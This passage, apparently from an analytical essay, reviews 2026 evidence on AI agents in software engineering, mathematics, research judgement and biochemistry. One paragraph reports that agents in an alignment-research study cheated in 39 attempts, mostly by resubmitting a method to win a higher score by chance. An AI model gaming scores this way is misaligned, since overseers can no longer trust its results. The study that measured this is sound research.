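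Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer code, but by only 12% in code from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Old code has more of what makes engineering difficult, such as undocumented decisions and parts that affect one another in unexpected ways. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Reviewers had more work because pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not increase, which is some evidence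 that the code no person reviewed was sound. But reversals mostly reveal faults that someone notices quickly, and He and colleagues had no data on security holes or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

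| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step from code to released software. Some of this may come from the measures used. Agents can write long-winded code, which inflates line counts, and a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each version without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New applications increased in most of them, but people's total use of new applications in the first three months did not rise in any. The additional applications may have been poor, or people may not have found them or had time for more applications. The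 data can't separate these explanations.

### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain

Suppose a team needs 100 hours of work for each release. It spends 36 hours writing code and 64 hours deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and publishing it. If agents make the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the total falls to 77. The team can now produce 1.3 releases in the time that one used to take. In general, if coding is a fraction f of the work and becomes s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

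1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours of work would remain, so output could rise to only 1.56 times its old level. If coding took 13 hours and agents halved the time for everything else, the total would be 45 hours and output would rise to 2.2 times its old level. The original 36 hours of coding are an assumption chosen to match the measured rise in releases. Nobody measured this share, and it surely differs between teams.

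Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code can't replace human effort at all, and higher values mean that it can do so more easily. If code and human effort have equal weight, the output of a stage is

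(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where c is the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, each as a multiple of its old level. If c is 2.8 and h stays at 1, output is 1.24 times what it was. An unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. At that point nearly all further progress has to come from the human side, or from agents that take over the human's part.

A shortage of reviewers limits what a company produces, but it doesn't show that agents can't review, so it bears on premise 3 less directly than it may seem. The limit on production shifted when the company that He and colleagues studied began to let automated reviewers approve some changes on their own.

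According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12% is a large amount of engineering at a company of that size, though those changes were probably smaller and more routine than average. The 88% may also include some changes that an agent could have finished alone. Still, the company had good reason to save its engineers' time and had some of the strongest models available, yet it continued to involve engineers in most changes.

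An older and better-known study, METR's randomised trial from 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The trial tested early-2025 tools on large, mature programs, where He and colleagues also found the smallest benefit. METR redesigned the experiment in February 2026, after many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI. It said that AI probably did speed developers up by then, so the 19% figure is out of date.

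### Physical engineering

For chips, mechanical design and process plants, there is little evidence from 2026 that a language-model agent can turn a vague request into a working physical product without an engineer's help.

One of the clearer demonstrations of machine design comes from a specialised model rather than a language-model agent. In *Transformer Transformer*, Ha, Liu and Song trained the model on descriptions of robots' bodies and movements. Given a motion that a robot has to perform, the model generates a complete design, including every link, joint and motor. The researchers built one of these designs, a robot that flings out a piece of cloth. It followed the intended motion with 73% less error than the original robot, and its highest joint speed was 30% lower.

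The result suggests that AI can do part of mechanical engineering well when the goal is a precise motion and a computer can predict how a design will move. Ha and colleagues chose the task, defined what counted as a good design and built the robot. A language-model agent that used such a model as a tool would still need to decide whether flinging the cloth was the right approach.

Agents' skill with software should carry over unevenly to hardware. Much of chip design is writing code that a simulator can test, and an agent that can rebuild gotree can probably do a good deal of it. But the problems that simulation misses appear only after a factory has made the chip, which takes weeks or months and is very expensive. For a chemical plant, even the simulator may be unreliable, because nobody has measured all the reactions that occur.

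### Engineering in a drug programme

Researchers on a drug programme need programs to analyse data and control instruments, and agents can already write many of these with little help. The researchers also need a way to produce the drug in quantity, as the Oxford chemists did for penicillin, and a form that survives storage and reaches the right part of the body.

The methods that worked for gotree fail here because they relied on running many tests repeatedly. Gotree had 2,001 tests, and the agent could rerun most of them after each change. A process chemist who makes one batch a week would need more than 38 years to run that many tests once. Running batches in parallel and using robots would shorten this, but each batch would still take time and use up material.

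Small trials are also less informative in chemistry than in computing. A factoring program that works on a small number will usually work on a larger one given enough time and memory, but a reaction that is safe in a flask can overheat in a tank, because a tank has less surface area per litre to lose heat through. The chemist has to foresee the problem or design a small experiment that would reveal it.

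The engineering half of premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement. Language models from the first half of 2026 could rebuild programs that would take a person weeks to rebuild, and at least one could redesign a faulty system about as well as a senior engineer. The claim remains plausible for engineering with slow tests and no finished example to copy, but mainly because few people have tried to automate such work, so there is little direct evidence for or against it. A process engineer doing this kind of work can manage with few experiments by understanding the chemistry well enough to choose them. An agent without that understanding would do the job poorly, however well it could program.

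## Scientific research by agents: checkable results and judgement

Choosing which experiment to run is only one stage of research, and a system could be good at the others without being good at this one. In the case of the compound that poisons the liver, a chemist first decides that the cause is worth finding. She then guesses that an enzyme turns the compound into something harmful, tests the compound on cells that lack the enzyme, and repeats the test in case the first result was a fluke. Finally, she judges whether the finding justifies redesigning the compound.

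By late 2026, language models had found ideas that nobody had published, worked them out and checked them, mainly in mathematics and computer science. There is much less evidence that they can choose good questions or judge what a result is worth.

### An algorithm that experts had missed

The best-documented discovery concerns two classic problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without substantial improvement, computer scientists adopted the working assumption that no method could lower either exponent. They used these assumptions, called the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, to argue that many other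 problems must be hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses by giving methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the 3SUM method saves about 1.6% of the steps, ignoring overheads, so it has no practical use yet. The result matters because much theory relied on the belief that no such methods existed.

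Claude, running as an internal Anthropic research model, found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, with no human input along the way.

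The algorithm combines an old method with known conversions. Researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network, in order to argue that the triangle question was hard. The same conversions mean that a fast method for triangles speeds up every problem that converts into it. The version that Claude solved amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute all the entries. Claude's method follows one of his algorithms but leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

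Anthropic gave the two researchers the algorithm in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's steps with known conversions, and worked out further consequences. An Anthropic model then translated the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After the paper appeared, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) described a different 3SUM algorithm in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. Their algorithm takes about five pages to explain.

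So Claude found the idea and carried it out without help. It also answered a more important question than the one it was given, which is a small piece of evidence that a model can choose questions well. However, a person had picked the field and the starting problem. The published account also covers only the successful session, so we can't tell from it how often such sessions fail.

### More proofs, and a dispute over credit

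Another old problem is to find the minimum spanning tree of a network, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that solves it in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices. Any method has to read all the links, so none can be faster by more than a constant factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the ideas. Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that this way of working has become standard in his field.

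OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory solved half of one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that it is on 26 October. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

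A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. The complaint also matters for judging what the model did, because checking by computer that each step follows doesn't show how many of the steps were already in the literature.

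Mathematicians disagree about credit more generally. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that thousands have signed a declaration reserving credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Tao and colleagues (2026), a group of 25 Fields Medalists, accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but object that companies treat solving them as a benchmark when the real goal is understanding. On this view, the shorter 3SUM algorithm was a contribution in its own right, even though the question was already settled.

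The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which also came from work with AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, a certain function equals zero only at points on one straight line. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof shows that AI can contribute to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. The 3SUM session is still better evidence of what a model can do alone, because people's exact contribution to it was recorded.

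Models are also good at more routine research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors were in the human solutions.

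At a 98% success rate, a chain of fifty such calculations, each depending on the one before, would be free of errors only 36% of the time if errors were independent. Somebody had also already decided what to calculate and stated it precisely, which can be much of the work in physics.

These results weaken the argument in two places. Even if a breakthrough needs long dependent work and new findings (premise 1), that doesn't rule out language models, which have now done such work and produced such findings. Premise 3 concerns biochemistry, so a proof cannot refute it directly. But the results remove one reason for believing it, the idea that a system trained mostly on text can only repeat what people have written.

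Mathematics doesn't require observations or experiments. If Claude's first twenty approaches to 3SUM were wrong, it could find that out by calculating. But a chemist with twenty wrong explanations for a compound's toxicity has to run experiments to discover that they are wrong, and needs to choose those experiments well.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments, using eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described an experiment in words, without writing any code. A separate agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) carried it out, and the model read the report and decided what to try next. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked in the same way, at least two per problem, and the best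 human attempt at each problem was the standard.

They measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So on these problems, it chose experiments more efficiently than people with direct research experience. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

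The researchers also sorted the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' submissions by originality, using a language model to search the literature.

| Class | Meaning | Share of the experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe and adjusts the settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | 8% |
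| Invented | Includes a part with no precedent in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from their best runs. The experts produced nothing invented either, so this doesn't show that models lack original ideas. Apparently, either the problems rewarded good combinations of known methods or 40 hours of computing was too little for anything riskier. Claude's 3SUM algorithm would probably count as modified, since it changes the structure of a published method, but it still overturned two long-standing hypotheses.

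Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest human participants first repeated the same experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and tended to test several changes at once, whereas people usually tested one at a time. Both habits could do real harm in a medical laboratory, where results vary more and repeats cost more.

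All eight problems came with a quick and accurate score. To test how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores as they worked. Still, a drop of about half would fit with the models' skill depending partly on fast feedback.

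In a separate test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The baseline was to guess that each experiment would score the same as the previous one, and chance variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between the baseline and that limit. Better predictions would matter a great deal in medicine, because a researcher who can foresee an experiment's result doesn't have to spend six months running it.

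### Agents against 28 safety researchers

Anthropic has compared agents with human researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model out of the behaviour, tried them and shared the results. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

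On each of three to five tests, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, so agents could not succeed by improving behaviour on only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method improved behaviour on a further test the agents had never seen.

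For the comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was far from equal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could repeatedly see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about five points. The experiment shows that agents can search a large space of methods quickly, but not that their first ideas are better than an expert's.

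A second comparison is more informative about judgement. The researchers started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance on where to start added little, at least for problems that can be scored quickly.

The agents mostly chose conventional methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family that already dominated the literature. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the scores were as good or better, but the methods did not consistently hold up in a broader test of behaviour. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

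### Choosing questions and judging their worth

People had chosen the failures and built the tests. Studies of how models make these choices themselves are smaller, and their results are harder to interpret.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, made 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine learning papers. They showed models the aim of the research and its results so far, and asked them to choose between a direction that people had written and an alternative. Rewording the question mostly didn't remove the models' disagreements with the human choices. Different models also tended to depart from the human choices in the same way, often preferring to test an idea at a larger scale or in more settings. That is rarely a foolish choice, and nobody knows whether the human choices were better. But if all models lean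 the same way, an organisation that polls several of them will get less varied opinions than the number of models suggests.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and, if each pair counts once, would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. Because the researchers tested several models, one of them could easily have reached 60% by luck. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models and found two of them near chance and one below it.

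Surprisingly, models this strong at mathematics do no better than guessing on such a test. However, the labels record what experts prefer, not which proposals turned out well. Humans disagree with the labels about a quarter of the time, and a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The test is also too small to show whether newer models are slightly better or worse than older ones.

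Another weakness of two-option questions is that many models change their answer when the order of the options changes. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test with 502 questions about decisions in long tasks, therefore asks each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counts an answer only if it is right both times. A model that guesses separately each time will score about 25%, and one that always picks the first option will score zero.

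METR's tests are closer to research work. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. The team also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also states that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true, because a design might meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would want to use. On that reading, the models have improved a good deal in a year but do not yet produce designs that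 specialists find useful.

In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous tests, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Choosing the wrong measure of success is a particularly serious mistake because an agent can then work efficiently towards the wrong goal.

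### Why training favours checkable work

The usual explanation for this pattern is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can score a model's attempts quickly, cheaply and accurately. Suppose training needs a million scored attempts. If each check takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can finish in under three hours. If each attempt is a choice of research direction that takes two years to evaluate, even a company that could pursue a million directions at once would wait two years for one round of feedback. Many of the scores would also be misleading, since good directions sometimes fail through bad luck.

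The post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how researchers use this explanation to forecast that models will continue to improve quickly at proofs and programs but much more slowly at choosing what to work on. They reason that even scientists who review a paper often can't tell how important it will be, so the only real test is its effect on the world over time. Scores from another language model or from human raters will therefore not be enough.

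One weak point in the forecast is that developers don't have to wait for new results. They could train a model to predict the known outcomes of thousands of past research decisions from what people knew at the time. Chen and colleagues propose something similar for AI safety, with forecasters that learn from earlier generations of models and past experiments. However, a language model's training data may already include the outcomes, and journals publish far more successes than failures.

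The reinforcement-learning explanation also has less direct support than its popularity suggests. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations for agents' uneven abilities against METR's records of agents at work, and found little or no support for any of them. This suggests that no simple, measurable property distinguishes the tasks that agents find hard. But the post attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data, so the result does not refute the reinforcement-learning explanation.

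### Whether skill transfers to open-ended work

If skill at checkable problems carries over to open-ended ones, developers can improve research judgement without scoring it directly. There are good reasons to expect some transfer. A long proof involves many decisions that no checker scores, such as which lemma to try and when to abandon an approach. METR's rating of test design rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, and METR reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks in general. In *TasteVal*, models became better at choosing experiments, possibly as a by-product of general progress. Hiding the scoring method reduced the performance of the older and the newer model by similar proportions, so there was no sign that the newer one depended more on a visible score.

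Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which they call a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. Their view fits the *TASTE* reruns, in which newer models did no better than older ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

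The AI companies' experience partly supports them. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

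Poor judgement may not fully explain gaps of that size. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the software. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own employees need, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The remaining gap could reflect poor judgement, unclear instructions or both. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to separate these causes.

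The two views are also less opposed than they sound. Suppose the length of checkable task that agents can do doubles every four months, and the length of open-ended task doubles every twelve. After a year, the first has grown eightfold and the second twofold, so the ratio between them has quadrupled. Skill would be transferring to open-ended tasks even as the chasm grew. The disagreement is about how fast agents will improve on open-ended tasks, and whether that will be fast enough to matter. Tests as small as *TASTE* can't measure that rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

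Drug research lies between the kinds of work in these studies. In *TasteVal*, scoring a submission typically took less than ten minutes, while a test on liver cells may take days and an animal study months. An agent that chooses experiments well when feedback is fast might still choose well when it can run only a dozen, particularly if it knows enough biochemistry to rule out most possibilities beforehand. Without that knowledge, it would have to learn by experiment what an expert already knows.

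## What it means to understand biochemistry

A person can understand biochemistry in one way and not in another. A pharmacologist may have read every paper about a liver enzyme and still be unable to keep liver cells alive for a week, while a good technician can keep them alive without knowing what the enzyme does. The other half of premise 3, that current language models lack a deep understanding of biochemistry, can therefore mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

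| What understanding could mean | How to test it | Example: the compound that poisons the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling what is published | Ask for a fact that appears in a particular paper, patent or database | Find a report that a similar compound damaged the liver |
| Predicting what a molecule, protein or cell will do | Ask for an unpublished measurement, and compare the answer with the true result and with a crude guess | Estimate how tightly the compound binds to an enzyme |
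| Explaining by mechanism | Ask what an untried intervention will do and why, in cases where a crude guess goes wrong | Say which enzyme to block to protect the cells, before anyone has blocked it |
| Practical skill | Ask for a working experiment | Keep liver cells alive and behaving normally for long enough to test the compound |

### Recalling what is published

Language models know a lot of published biology, but they are worse at finding a particular fact than that knowledge suggests. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from around the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on more than 1,900 tasks from biology research. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on an easier set of tests from 2024, partly because the new questions are not multiple choice.

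Web search helped models considerably with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. Models read a figure well when they were given it as an image, less well when they were given the whole paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper themselves. Scientific databases, which often contain several entries with similar names, were among the hardest sources even for models with tools.

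OpenAI's test is closer to the daily work of a drug company. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks, such as interpreting conflicting results or designing an experiment, written by 173 scientists with industry experience. Each task has about 25 criteria, and a model passes if it earns 70% of the credit. In June 2026, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks, and the general model GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%.

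GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those with data files or links. It passed 24.0% of tasks that required an exact sequence or structure and 14.8% of those that required a number. On 109 tasks, it typically earned at least half the credit but passed less than a fifth of the time, often because it overlooked a constraint or left a calculation incomplete. Such errors matter because a piece of DNA with a few wrong letters may be useless.

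The announcement gives no score for human scientists, so we can't tell from 36.1% whether the model knows less than they do. Some failures come from clumsy handling of long sequences, which ordinary software can fix. Laurent and colleagues found that tools greatly improved models' work with DNA sequences and nearly removed the differences between models. Scores can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September on a test of scientific research by agents, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, released in June.

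### Predicting the shape and binding of proteins

The great success in prediction came from AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised model of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can stick to. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for the proteins of the human body, and has since extended them to more than 200 million proteins.

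Transformer gives three reasons why predicting protein shapes was unusually suitable for machine learning. Structural biologists had spent decades collecting measured shapes in the Protein Data Bank in a clean, standard format. The answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and scientists already had ways to check predictions. AlphaFold also draws on evolution by comparing a protein with its relatives in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so the comparison reveals which parts are probably close to each other.

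Newer models predict the shape of a protein together with whatever it binds, which helps researchers choose among designs for new proteins. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared several of these models on 3,532 designs, 391 of which had bound their targets in the laboratory. The comparison used average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every binder above every failure and about equal to the share of designs that bind if the ranking is random. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, the newer ESMFold2-Fast scored 0.62, and a combination of three recent models scored 0.66.

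Other models propose the designs. Early design projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 proteins to find a few that would bind, whereas recent methods need tens or hundreds. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2, from the nonprofit Biohub, produced proteins that bind tightly to five targets in cancer and immunology. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a test of more than a million candidates on 133 targets, with success rates of up to 63.5%. Success in that test meant binding to the target, which doesn't establish that a protein would work as a treatment.

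Language models can also make some of these predictions without specialised tools. In June 2026, Anthropic asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. It checked the predictions against unpublished experiments by Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models, which had not been explicitly trained for the task, did better than dedicated protein models. This is evidence against Ricks's view that a model trained on human language will be poor at biology. However, Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the easiest trait of such a virus to predict.

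### Why disease is harder than structure

Sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis can each be traced to a single faulty molecule, but most common diseases can't. Cancer is more than 200 diseases. A breast tumour sends signals through the blood that prepare other organs for its spread, so even a perfect model of every protein in the breast would miss part of how the cancer spreads. A drug's effect also has to carry through from the protein to the cell, the organ and the patient, and a prediction can fail at any of these levels.

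Calculating from the laws of physics doesn't solve this. As Du explains, computers can solve the full equations of quantum physics only for tens of atoms. One approximation handles hundreds of atoms and a cruder one handles millions, but a cell contains far more.

The alternative is to learn from data, but the most useful data are scarce. A catalogue of healthy and diseased cells may show that a gene is unusually active in a disease without showing whether it causes the damage or responds to it. To find out, someone has to intervene by switching the gene off. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million pairs, and the effect of intervening on a pair can differ by cell type and over time. A well-known dataset of such interventions covers 124 pairs in one cell type.

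Two patients with the same diagnosis can also have tumours with different mutations, and the mixture of cells in each tumour changes during treatment. Measuring the contents of a cell usually kills it, so a biopsy shows researchers some of the cells at one moment, but they can't follow those cells afterwards. No equivalent of the Protein Data Bank records how thousands of tumours developed and what would have changed their course.

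### Predicting what a cell will do

Researchers have nevertheless trained large models on millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how cells work in general. A useful model of this kind could predict how a cell responds when someone changes a gene's activity. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, August 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple predictions.

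In one test, the models learned from experiments that had boosted 100 genes singly and 62 pairs of genes together in a line of cancer cells. They then had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The crude guess was that the effects of two genes simply add up:

activity with both boosted = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − activity with neither

Suppose another gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is boosted and 6 when B is boosted. The predicted activity when both are boosted is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses no data about pairs.

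The cases where the formula fails are more interesting, because explaining them is close to the third meaning of understanding. If the true value is 10, the genes reinforce each other, and a good account of the mechanism should explain why. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 such interactions, about 4% of the combinations they examined. None of the models was better at finding interactions than a guess that boosting both genes changes nothing. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did.

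None of the models consistently beat a simple average or a simple linear model at predicting the effects of altering a single gene when their training data included no alterations of that gene. The best method was a linear model trained on the same kind of intervention in another type of cell. Training on catalogues of untreated cells added little. This comparison suggests that a shortage of data about interventions is a large part of the problem, although the study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

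Later results are somewhat better. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a contest in which more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for an experiment that reduced the activity of 300 genes in human stem cells. Models became better at distinguishing the effects of different genes and at identifying which other genes would respond. They still did not consistently beat crude guesses on every measure, and nearly all were worse than a simple average at predicting exact levels of activity. The winning team combined deep learning with classical statistics. Exaggerating predictions raised scores on one measure, so part of the progress may come from learning how the scoring worked.

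Simple methods remain hard to beat in other comparisons. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer studies in which the large models do better on some measures, and describes the question as open. The question will be hard to settle while researchers use different tests. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* criticizes many papers at a major 2026 conference for introducing a new model together with a new test on which that model came first.

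### Explaining by mechanism

Unlike the cell models in these tests, which produce only numbers, language models readily produce explanations, but it is hard to find out whether those explanations are right. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Claude Mythos 5 to those from older Claude models about 80% of the time. An independent laboratory has since found support for one of the hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

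Preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it is true, because a wrong explanation can be more convincing than a right one. The *E. coli* case is better evidence, but one success means little unless we know how many other hypotheses failed. A more informative test would have a model predict the results of a hundred unusual interventions before anyone carries them out, and compare its predictions with those of a crude formula like the additive one. If the model's explanations don't lead to better predictions than the formula, they add nothing useful, even if they contain a lot of biology.

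### Practical skill

Many experiments fail for reasons that have little to do with theory, such as a contaminated reagent or cells left too long in the cold. Most tests of models in this area use protocols, the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment. For *LABBench2*, experts took real protocols, introduced an error such as a wrong temperature, and described the bad result it would cause. The model had to find the error. *K-Bench* (2026) lists related tests, including BioLP-bench, which also uses protocols with planted errors, and BenchBench-Protocol, in which models modify a protocol.

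Finding a planted error is easier than finding a real one, since the model is told that the text contains one. A real problem such as a contaminated reagent would not appear in the protocol. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out both laboratory work and projects that take days or weeks of repeated attempts.

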